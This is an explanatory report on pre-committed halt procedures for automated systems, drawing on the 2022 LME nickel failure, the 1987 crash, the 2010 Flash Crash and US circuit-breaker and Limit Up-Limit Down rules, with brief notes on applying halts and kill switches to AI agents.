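# Pre-committed halt and review procedures for fast-moving failures of automated systems

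## What a pre-committed halt is and why it is designed in advance

A pre-committed halt is a temporary stop to an automated activity under rules that its operator or a regulator wrote before anything went wrong. US stock markets have had such rules since 1988, the year after a crash in which prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Nuclear reactors and refineries have similar rules, and AI developers and governments have recently begun to write some for AI systems. The rules are written in advance because an automated system can fail faster than the people responsible for it can find out, meet and agree on what to do.

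The London nickel market failed in this way on 8 March 2022. The London Metal Exchange (LME) is an organised market that matches buyers with sellers under its own rulebook. Its main nickel product is a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell at a set price three months later. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the exchange £9.2 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes the night almost minute by minute. Trading opened at 1.00 a.m. London time, with the price already up by two thirds since the previous morning and only a junior team in Hong Kong on duty. The exchange's system rejected orders outside its price bands, which are ranges set around a recent price, and traders rang to complain. At 4.49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000 a tonne, the team switched the bands off. The price then rose by 44% in one 24-minute stretch, to $101,365. The team's emails went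 to mailboxes that nobody read at night. A board member found out because he woke at about 5.30 and checked the price on his phone. The exchange stopped trading at 8.15 a.m.

Managers improvised that stop, deciding during the failure whether and when to close the market. The afternoon before, a committee of the exchange had discussed a rule that would suspend trading once the price had risen by a certain percentage, but put the idea off. Most members expected the price to fall back, and the exchange had no "robust rules" ready and no agreed percentage. That evening a board member reassured a trading firm that the exchange could still step in at its discretion. Nobody told the Hong Kong team to call London if the price kept rising.

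A pre-committed halt replaces that kind of discretion with a procedure that people can read beforehand. Who may switch off a rule matters as much as the threshold it sets. The nickel case complicates the contrast between rules and discretion, because the price bands were also a rule fixed in advance. The staff on duty saw them as an obstacle to honest trades and removed them without asking anyone senior.

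### The seven parts of a halt procedure

A halt procedure can be short. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, an operator whose nuclear reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause, record the findings and wait for the Commission's permission before restarting. A fully specified procedure has seven parts: trigger, authority, scope, duration, preservation of evidence, restart rule and post-halt review.

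The trigger is the measured event or finding that sets off the halt. For a halt of the whole US stock market, it is a fall in the S&P 500, an index that tracks the combined price of stocks in about 500 large American companies. The official guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, lists the limits as 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. Anyone watching the index can see whether it has crossed one of them. Triggers for AI systems are seldom this clear. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that the firm running the system largely judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a stop.

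A pre-committed halt specifies who has the authority to order the stop, or whether a program makes it automatically. Anyone may press the red stop button beside an escalator. In a California oil refinery, according to Perez, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. At the LME, as the FCA noted when it announced the fine, only designated senior managers could decide whether the market was still orderly. They were off duty in London that night, and the staff at work could disable the price bands but not stop trading.

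A halt's scope is what it stops, which can be one order, one stock, one firm, one model or a whole market. US exchanges use two scopes at once. A 7% fall in the index stops the whole market, while a price band around each stock stops only that stock, for five minutes, if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. If the scope is too narrow, the problem can move to another market. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, traders shut out of one market go to a connected one, so the American stock and futures markets halt together. Scope also includes the hours when a halt can apply. The single-stock bands apply from 9.30 a.m. to 4.00 p.m., and Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) describes plans for US exchanges to trade 23 hours a day from early December 2026.

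A halt's duration is distinct from its restart rule. A 7% or 13% fall before 3.25 p.m. halts US trading for at least 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the day's session. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the present rules permanent. Each exchange reopens its stocks by auction after the 15 minutes, but the rules set no deadline for trading to resume. The reactor rule has no set duration, and the plant stays off until the nuclear regulator is satisfied. A timed halt seems to suit a failure that may pass by itself, such as a panic. If the cause may outlast the halt, someone other than the operator should probably decide when to restart.

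Preserving evidence is the step people under pressure forget most easily. After an aircraft accident, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the operator to keep the wreckage, the flight recorders and all records until investigators take over. The operator may move wreckage only to free people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. With software, the repair can destroy traces of the fault. After a serious incident, the European Commission's *Article 73*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to tell the authorities before altering it in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. The LME kept no reliable record of when its staff had changed the price bands, and for several months it could not give the FCA complete answers.

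A post-halt review is an examination promised before the halt, with a named reviewer and a deadline. The SEC's order requires the exchanges to analyse any market-wide halt and report, with recommendations, within six months. The LME also published an independent review, in January 2023, but commissioned it only after the failure. Rule-makers often leave out the later parts of the procedure. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding duties to stop, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when to resume.

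### Reasons for deciding beforehand

The plainest reason to design a halt in advance is that there may be too little time to decide on one during a failure. The LME's price bands, even after they were widened, had limited nickel to a move of $6,000 an hour, but without them the price moved $41,365 in 79 minutes. At 6.07 a.m. a board member wrote to colleagues that the exchange needed to suspend trading, and another agreed. The suspension took effect two hours and eight minutes later, after a draft notice and a meeting at 7.30. Some of that delay was deliberate, because managers aimed to stop trading before 9.00, when the exchange had to collect money from traders with losing positions. Other failures are too fast for any meeting, since a mistyped order or a faulty trading program can push a price past its limits within seconds.

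The LME afterwards adopted a daily limit of 15% from the last closing price, as Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) records. On the night of the failure, nickel was up 12% at 2.54 a.m. and 25% at 4.42, so a limit of that size would have taken effect at least three and a half hours before the managers acted. It is less certain that the limit would have helped. In its reply to the fine, the LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that price bands could have prevented the disorder, and the largest driver of the price was private trades made outside the exchange.

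The person in charge may also have motives not to stop the system. Perez observes that whoever profits from a running system may lack an incentive to interrupt it. A stop loses business and annoys customers today, while the harm it prevents is still only a forecast. In the nickel case the pressure was fairly mild. Traders asked the Hong Kong team to let higher-priced trades through, and the team saw its job as helping them. In London a board member was confident that the price would not keep rising. A limit set in advance does not depend on anyone resisting such pressure or confidence during the event.

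Everyone else can also plan around a rule if they know it in advance. Nicholas Brady and Robert Glauber, who ran the commission that proposed the American halts after the 1987 crash, argue in *Circuit breakers are doing their job, but don't close the markets* that the halts work because investors already know about them. They were writing in March 2020, when the market had just halted four times in ten days. They contrast these halts with Hong Kong's in 1987, when the exchange's chairman closed the market without warning and it took a week to reopen. Investors grow more frightened when they cannot sell and do not know when they will be able to.

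Brady and Glauber are judging their own proposal, and one closed exchange is little evidence, but the mechanism is believable. A firm that expects a 15-minute halt can arrange cash and staff for it, whereas a rumour of an unplanned closure gives everyone a reason to sell before it happens. Publishing a limit also warns investors that liquidity, the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price much, can run out. The MIT Golub Center also thinks it important that a pause gives the firms that process trades and collect payments time to catch up.

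### What a fixed rule can get wrong

A halt rule written in advance depends on a guess about what a failure will look like. The first market-wide halt in the United States, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5%, because the rule set its limits in index points rather than percentages. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest limit at 10%. In May 2010 the market dropped 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. The SEC has changed the limits several times since 1988, but the current ones are still estimates.

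False alarms do more harm where stopping is dangerous. An emergency stop can injure people riding an escalator. Cutting the power to a chemical plant mid-reaction can cause the release the operators wanted to avoid, so plants shut down in a set order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown.

A halt rule that is known in advance also gives people a reason to act before it triggers. The magnet effect is the tendency of a price to move faster toward a halt limit because traders expect the halt. The MIT Golub Center reports that studies of real futures prices have given mixed results, while more recent simulations suggest that the effect would predominate. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes research in which badly designed halts amplify the price swings they are meant to calm. The LME's managers also worried on 7 March that suspending the market might lead to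 an even bigger price move when it reopened.

These objections apply more to which limit to choose than to whether to plan a halt in advance, since an improvised closure can build up the same pressure and gives nobody time to prepare. They do mean that someone has to revisit the limits, and that a procedure needs some way to stop a failure that no trigger describes.

### Circuit breakers, kill switches and reversals

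A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows an activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit fixed in advance. A kill switch is a control that lets a person or program stop a system at once, whether or not anything has crossed a limit. It can therefore deal with a failure that nobody foresaw, provided that someone uses it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. (AI researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for a technique of training models to break off harmful outputs, which is a different thing.)

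Neither device undoes what has already happened. In trading, an order is an instruction to buy or sell that stays open until the exchange matches it with someone on the other side. *Kill functionality*, an article in the trading rules that Britain took over from the European Union, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. This power does not cover trades that the exchange has already matched. For exchanges, the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* lists cancelling open orders and revoking completed transactions as separate measures. An exchange can revoke transactions when its own volatility controls or trading system malfunction. On 8 March, the LME halted trading at 8.15 and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, which took away deals that sellers believed they had closed.

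The same distinction matters for an AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks using software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little or no step-by-step approval. The model only produces output, which a surrounding program turns into actions. Perez explains that operators can therefore halt the agent by revoking the program's passwords or cutting its connections, whatever the model writes next. Halting the agent doesn't recall messages it has already sent, and tasks it has scheduled elsewhere may still run. The LME could cancel a night's trading because it held a record of both sides of every trade, but nobody holds a comparable record for a leaked password or a file deleted without a backup.

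## The 1987 crash and the first market-wide halts in the United States

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies' shares, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The crash led to the first market-wide halt rule in the United States. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), a commission run by Brady and Glauber, reconstructed the crash from trading records. Prices had begun to slide the previous Wednesday, after poor trade figures pushed up interest rates and a tax bill threatened company takeovers. By Friday's close the market had lost about a tenth of its value.

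### How the selling fed on itself

Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. The investor follows a formula that calls for selling as prices fall, gradually moving the fund from shares into cash. Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures instead of the shares themselves. These contracts, which traded mainly at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), track the price of a basket of shares, and selling them was quicker and cheaper than selling each share in New York. The strategy made sense for one fund, but investors holding $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were using it together, so each round of sales lowered prices and triggered more sales.

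The task force calculated how much the insurers still had to sell when the markets closed on Friday. A typical formula required an investor to sell more than 20% of its holdings after a 10% fall. For $60 billion of holdings, that meant selling at least $12 billion, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could make the same calculation, and some sold early, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had finished. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relied on specialists, dealers who each had a duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks. On Monday morning their combined buying power was at most $3 billion.

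Specialists could not open many stocks for the first hour that day because so many sell orders were waiting. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, which made futures look much cheaper than shares. Traders responded with index arbitrage, in which they buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. This normally keeps share prices in New York and futures prices in Chicago together. The arbitrageurs sold shares based on the out-of-date prices, received less than they expected, and from about 10.50 a.m. rushed to buy futures. Both markets rallied for an hour.

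The insurers' sales then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11.40 a.m. and 2.00 p.m. the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, with the last 100 points lost after reports that the NYSE might close. By then the exchange's electronic order system was so far behind that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. Without their trades, futures fell far below the value of the shares they tracked. Investors in New York took the gap as a sign that prices would fall further and stopped buying, and the Dow lost almost 300 more points in the last 75 minutes.

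The financial system came closer to breaking down on Tuesday. The NYSE had barred brokers from using its order system for arbitrage on their own account. Futures fell 27% between 10.00 a.m. and 12.15 p.m., to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the Dow itself was near 1,700. Chicago's options exchange stopped trading at 11.45 under a rule, written in advance, that required at least 80% of the stocks in its index to be open in New York. The other exchanges had no matching rule. The CME stopped at 12.15, partly because of a rumour that the NYSE was about to close. The Dow rose 125 points while the futures market was shut and lost almost 100 in the half hour after it reopened. Prices recovered that afternoon, once large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

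Payments were also in trouble. Clearinghouses collect money from traders with losing positions and pass it to those with winning ones. On Monday they had demanded $3 billion from their member firms, but under their rules the winners had to wait until Tuesday. The CME's clearinghouse did not pay two firms the $1.5 billion it owed them until after 3.00 p.m., while false rumours spread that it had failed. No clearinghouse defaulted. The Federal Reserve had promised before the market opened to keep the system supplied with cash, but some banks still cut back their lending because they could not tell which firms were sound.

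### The argument for planned halts

The task force concluded that shares, futures and options were in effect one market, so a halt should stop all of them together. The pause would give clearinghouses, banks and brokers time to settle up and check who could pay. It would also give investors who buy on their own estimate of a company's worth time to gather information and catch up with those selling by formula. Exchanges could publish order imbalances, the difference between shares offered and shares wanted, to attract those buyers. The task force also hoped that halts would discourage strategies like portfolio insurance, since a fund that expects trading to stop cannot plan on selling huge amounts in an afternoon.

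A halt can also trap investors who want to get out. The task force replied that the crash had trapped them anyway, through a clogged order system, jammed telephone lines, unresponsive dealers and exchanges that shut at different times. Without a plan, it said, investors would depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". This is a good argument for halts in a crash as severe as that of 1987, but it gives no reason to halt a market that is still working.

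Greenwald and Stein, two economists from the task force's staff, later made the case more formally in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). They start from the limitations of ordinary orders. A market order trades at whatever price is available when it reaches the exchange. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, but the investor has to choose that price before knowing what everyone else is about to do. These limitations hardly matter on a quiet day, because prices move little between the decision and the trade.

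After a flood of sell orders, buyers may hold back because they don't know what price they will pay. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. Suppose a fund thinks a share is worth $50 and the last reported price is $45. If price reports are running late, a market order might go through at $38 or at $55. A limit order at $50 would keep the fund from paying more than that, but it might go through just after bad news has cut the share's value to $35. The fund may therefore wait, although it would happily buy at a known price of $45. When many buyers wait, sellers find even less demand, the price falls further, and the next buyer is even less sure what an order will cost.

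A halt can interrupt that sequence if the exchange collects orders during the pause and then executes them together at one price. Buyers can see roughly where the price will settle before they commit, so more of them take part. The economist Lucy Ackert notes in the Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* that Greenwald and Stein modelled a single stock. Their result therefore only suggests what would happen in a whole market.

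The economist Eugene Fama objected in 1989 that price limits may only delay the discovery of the true price. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam sets out the objection in a review for the British government, also called *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. If investors have good reason to think that companies are worth less, prices ought to fall, and stopping them today only postpones the rest of the fall. Regulators also cannot easily tell which price swings are excessive.

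One answer, based on Greenwald and Stein's argument, is that a price set while most buyers are waiting may not be the true one either. The 1987 crash gives this some support, since the futures price at midday on 20 October implied a Dow of 1,400, but the index had settled between 1,900 and 2,000 by the end of the year. However, Kyle and Obizhaeva find that the quantity of selling explains most of the decline, and that selling too fast may have made it somewhat worse. If they are right, a halt could have prevented only part of the fall.

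Tel Aviv's exchange did have circuit breakers in October 1987. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), found that the halts reduced the initial loss and the order imbalance at the next day's opening, but did not affect long-run prices. The long-run result fits Fama's view, and the short-run results fit the task force's. A slower fall can still help if it gives investors time to meet margin calls, which are demands for more cash to cover losses. Subrahmanyam explains that brokers who fear a client cannot pay may sell the client's shares into a falling market.

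### The 1988 rule and its shrinking limits

In May 1988 a working group of federal financial agencies proposed specific limits to carry out the task force's recommendation. All US markets for shares, options and index futures would halt for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. Robert Kirby, a member of the task force, thought this too timid. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, he proposed starting with something like a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall, so that halts would become a routine part of trading. The exchanges adopted the working group's limits that October as a trial, which regulators renewed every year.

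According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a 250-point fall was then equal to 12% and a 400-point fall to 19%. The working group had expected regulators to review the limits every quarter and keep them close to 12% and 20%. Instead, the point values stayed the same for more than eight years while share prices more than tripled. As the index rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt.

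| Date | Dow at previous close | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 points = 12% | 400 points = 19% |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 250 points = 4.5% | 400 points = 7% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points = 4.5% | 550 points = 7.1% |

On 8 March 1996 a sell-off came close to halting the market, and the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Rethinks Stock Market ‘Circuit Breakers’* (1996) reported that a growing number of traders, investors and academics considered the rules outdated. That July regulators approved halving the length of both halts. They also urged the exchanges to raise the limits, but the stock and futures exchanges had to agree on new ones, which may partly explain why they did not settle on 350 and 550 points until early 1997. By October the market had risen enough to bring the first limit back down to 4.5%. Restoring the 1988 percentages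 would have required limits of about 926 and 1,466 points.

### The first halt, on 27 October 1997

Turmoil in Asian markets had made investors worry about the profits of American companies, and prices slipped through the morning of Monday 27 October. At 1.59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first limit, then regained about 70 points by 2.10. It fell again, most sharply at about 2.16, and steadied briefly after 2.20 and at 2.34. It crossed the limit at 2.36, when the index was at 7,361.04, down 354.37 points, according to CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997).

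Shares, options and index futures all stopped for 30 minutes, so the markets stayed coordinated, unlike in 1987, but the halt achieved little else. SEC staff interviewed the most active trading firms, and none reported a shortage of capital or cash that needed attention. A few used the time to check their orders and systems, but most waited. The NYSE published expected reopening prices for only a few stocks, because most had no large imbalance to report. The task force had designed halts for markets with too few buyers and doubts about who could pay, and neither problem was serious after a fall of 4.5%.

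Trading resumed at 3.06, and within four minutes more than 82% of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE had reopened. Buyers then began to withdraw. Futures dropped sharply, which traders in New York took as a sign that the second limit was close. Over the next 24 minutes S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10% a minute, ten times the morning's rate. The average gap between buying and selling prices on completed trades widened from 10.6 cents a share in the morning to 18.1 cents. At 3.30 the Dow crossed the 550-point limit. The rule required a one-hour halt, but the exchange normally closed at 4.00, so trading was over for the day. The Dow had lost 554.26 points, or 7.18%.

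Nearly all the firms believed that the second limit had a strong magnet effect. The SEC staff thought this possible but could not establish it from a single afternoon. One firm lost over $1 million on an options position that it could not close out because the market closed early. Traders warned that such losses could be severe on a day when many options expire. On Tuesday morning the Dow fell another 188 points by 10.06, but it closed 337 points up.

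The episode also came close to testing Kirby's idea of smaller, routine halts. A fall of 100 points in 1988 would have been about 5% of the Dow, only slightly more than the fall that stopped trading in 1997. One unfamiliar 30-minute halt cannot show how traders would react to a 15-minute halt they were used to, but it does suggest that a pause helps little while buyers and sellers can still find each other.

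### The revisions of 1998 and 2012

Within days, NYSE chairman Richard Grasso conceded that the limits might have been too tight (Los Angeles Times, 1997). SEC staff found 11 earlier days since 1945 on which the Dow's percentage fall had matched or exceeded the first limit. Every firm they interviewed thought that limit was too low, and no trader saw a need for the early close. At a Senate hearing in January 1998, regulators and most senators said that markets should stay open whenever possible.

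The new rule, which took effect in April 1998, set limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The NYSE converted them into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month, so the limits rose with the market without a new agreement each time. A 10% fall after 2.30 p.m. no longer caused a halt, which protected the normal close. The stock and futures limits still did not fully match, because the CME stopped its S&P 500 futures from falling more than 20% in a day, while shares could fall by up to 30% before 2.00 p.m.

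The first revision had corrected a rule that stopped a working market, but the replacement rule then failed to halt trading during a real breakdown, which led to a second revision. Ackert explains that the exchanges proposed it in 2011 because the market-wide halt had operated on only one day since 1988. The fall of 6 May 2010 had stopped just short of the 10% limit, and it reached its lowest point at about 2.45 p.m., too late in the day for even a 10% drop to halt trading.

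The SEC approved the current limits of 7%, 13% and 20% and shorter halts in 2012. The new rule replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which covers far more companies and is the basis for many futures and options. The exchanges recalculate the limits every day, and each of the two lower limits can halt trading only once a day.

| Rule | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 (Dow) | 10%: one hour before 2.00 p.m.; 30 minutes from 2.00 to 2.30; no halt later | 20%: two hours before 1.00 p.m.; one hour from 1.00 to 2.00; rest of the day later | 30%: rest of the day |
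| 2012 (S&P 500) | 7%: 15 minutes before 3.25 p.m.; no halt later | 13%: 15 minutes before 3.25 p.m.; no halt later | 20%: rest of the day |

The lowest limit, 7%, is now almost the same as the 7.1% fall that closed the market early in 1997, when traders called the closure pointless. But reaching it now has much milder consequences. If the market crossed the limit at 3.30 p.m., trading would continue until the normal close, and if it crossed at noon, trading would stop for only 15 minutes. No fall reached the new limits until March 2020.

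## The 2010 Flash Crash and price limits on single stocks

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did not reach the market-wide limits, but for a few minutes investors could buy shares in some large companies for a cent. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon from trading records. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes two failures in quick succession, one in stock index futures and one in individual shares. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were already scarce.

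### The sell order and the five-second pause

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 that trades at the CME in Chicago. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. In a similar sale within the previous year, the company's traders had done part of the work by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the sale took about twenty minutes.

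High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the volume, and because the program set its pace by volume alone, it sold faster. Between 2.45.13 and 2.45.27 the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, because it was highest when hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought.

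Duffy (2010), the CME's executive chairman at the time, told the Senate that traders then sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second at 2.45.28, and the price dropped 12.75 points, or roughly 1.2%. This triggered an automatic safeguard that paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097.

The CME built this safeguard to deal with stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. According to a special report by the FIA, a futures industry association, the pause is meant to break this chain, and traders can submit new orders while it lasts.

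CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the rally. The timing supports this, and so does Greenwald and Stein's argument that buyers return when they can see roughly what price they will pay. However, the E-mini had just lost more than 5% in under five minutes, so bargain hunters might have arrived even without the pause. The market remained fragile afterwards. According to the FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

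### Trades at a cent and the cancellations

The pause covered only futures. In New York, many of the worst stock prices came after it, while futures were recovering. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check the data and the firm's exposure. Each stop was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left some stocks with almost no buyers.

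Sell orders then reached stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers posted to meet their duty to quote some price and at which they never expected to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and some buy orders met high stub quotes and went through at almost $100,000 a share. However, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2.40 price.

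That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the stock's 2:40 p.m. price. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* puts the number of cancelled trades at nearly 21,000, and the official report counts more than 300 affected securities. The exchanges chose the 60% figure after the crash. A trader who had bought at half the 2:40 price kept the shares, while one who had bought at a third of it lost them. If the trader whose purchase was cancelled had already resold the shares, the cancellation left that trader owing shares to the new buyer.

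Trading firms told the regulators' staff that they were less willing to buy in a crash because they could not know which trades would stand. CME Group asked for fixed cancellation standards, an end to stub quotes, and short pauses like its own on every market. By the end of 2010 the SEC had approved rules on cancellations and stub quotes, but the market-wide adoption of pauses took longer.

### The dispute over causes

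The official report's emphasis on one sell order drew objections at once. CME Group replied that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the company behind the order sold more than half of them after the price had started to recover. Both points are fair, but the program still sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, when there were few buyers, and the report mainly criticized that speed.

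Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied high-frequency traders in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini transaction that day and on the three days before. Their 2014 revision concludes that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants, who got worse prices as a result. The version published in 2017 emphasises that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If so, a monitor watching for unusual behaviour by those firms would probably not have raised an alarm, because their ordinary trading became harmful only when combined with that of a very large seller.

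A third possible cause emerged in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing the E-mini market. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The authorities alleged that on 6 May 2010 Sarao kept at least $170 million of false sell orders in the market for over two hours, and that these made up at least a fifth of all waiting sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is doubtful, since he had switched off his spoofing program at about 2.40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used the same methods on many other days without a crash.

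Regulators could design a price limit without settling what caused the crash, because a rule that forbids trades far from the recent price works the same way whether a hedging program, a high-frequency firm or a spoofer moved the price.

### The emergency pauses of June 2010

The SEC approved a stopgap rule on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. According to PLANSPONSOR, any S&P 500 stock that rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes. The pause applied on all US exchanges at once. The rule began as a six-month trial, and the SEC later extended it to other shares and funds.

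A completed trade triggered the rule, so one mistaken trade could pause a healthy stock. Within a week, on 16 June, the rule paused the Washington Post Company after erroneous trades at about twice the going price, and on 29 June it paused Citigroup after a faulty trade. The exchanges could cancel such trades afterwards, but the false alarm had already stopped everyone else from trading the stock for five minutes. The rule also did not prevent the mistaken trades themselves.

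### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The exchanges proposed a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, in April 2011. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012, and the first stocks moved to it in April 2013. Under this system, exchanges must prevent trades outside a stock's price band, and they pause the stock only if its price stays at the edge of the band.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges that run the system, gives the formula:

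Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The system changes it only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, which keeps the bands from moving constantly. For stocks above $3, the bands are set 5% above and below the reference price in Tier 1, which covers the S&P 500, about 1,000 of the largest companies and the more heavily traded funds. The figure is 10% in Tier 2, which covers nearly everything else. Cheaper stocks have wider bands because a few cents are a large share of a low price. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double in width for all Tier 1 stocks and for the cheaper Tier 2 stocks.

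Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00. Its price band extends 5 per cent either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. A fund sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at whatever price it can get, but buyers want only 30,000 at $23.75 or above. After those 30,000 trade, the exchanges may not let the remaining 20,000 trade below $23.75, so those shares stay on offer at that price and the stock enters a limit state.

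The limit state lasts up to 15 seconds, during which the stock can still trade inside the band. If buyers take the 20,000 shares, or the fund withdraws its order, trading continues. If some of the shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause everywhere. Investors can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The listing exchange then reopens the stock by auction. If the auction price is $23.40, it becomes the new reference price, and the band moves to between $22.23 and $24.57.

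A mistaken order to sell at $12 could therefore not trade at $12, and the 15 seconds give other traders a chance to correct the error before trading pauses. In 2025, US stocks entered 97,195 limit states and the exchanges declared 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine limit states, which suggests that most limit states are resolved without a pause. There were still about 43 pauses on an average trading day. About 65% of pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of all securities.

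The bands do little to stop a slow decline. Because the reference price follows the market down, a stock can lose half its value in an afternoon without a pause if it never falls too far within five minutes. This is mostly deliberate, since a stock should fall when its company announces bad news.

### The failed reopenings of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, after Chinese share prices slumped, US stocks opened sharply lower and the exchanges declared 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange. Dealers usually keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket through arbitrage. That morning many of the underlying shares opened late or traded erratically, so dealers could not tell what the baskets were worth and held back from arbitrage. One large fund that tracked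 the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter, while the index itself was down only about 5%.

The pauses were supposed to attract buyers at that point, but the way trading reopened often kept them from working. Some reopening auctions limited the new price to a narrow range around the last one. When filling the waiting orders required a price outside that range, the auction left many of them unfilled, and trading resumed with the same imbalance that had caused the pause. Other exchanges could also resume trading after ten minutes, even if the listing exchange had been unable to hold its auction.

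Reference prices caused further trouble because, if a security opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which was a poor guide to the security's value when the two were far apart. A fund whose price had started the day much too low could then hit the upper edge of its band as it recovered, which paused trading again and held the price below its proper level.

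The exchanges and the SEC changed the rules in stages. Since an amendment in April 2016, a security that opens without a trade has used the previous day's closing price as its first reference price. Under an amendment of January 2017, a paused stock stays closed everywhere until the listing exchange reopens it, and trading cannot resume until new price bands are in place.

The listing exchanges also adopted a common procedure for the auctions that reopen trading after a pause. In the example above, where the stock paused at $23.75, the auction could settle anywhere between $22.56 (5% lower) and the old upper band of $26.25. If the waiting orders could only be matched at a lower price, the exchange would extend the pause by five minutes and move the lower limit down by $1.19. It would repeat this until buyers and sellers could agree on a price within the limits, so five minutes became the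 minimum length of a pause.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The exchanges made no substantive change to Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) in 2025, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to adjust the daytime bands. Its annual review mainly counts limit states and pauses by type of security and time of day. These counts can show that a band is badly set, but they provide little evidence of whether a pause helped the stock.

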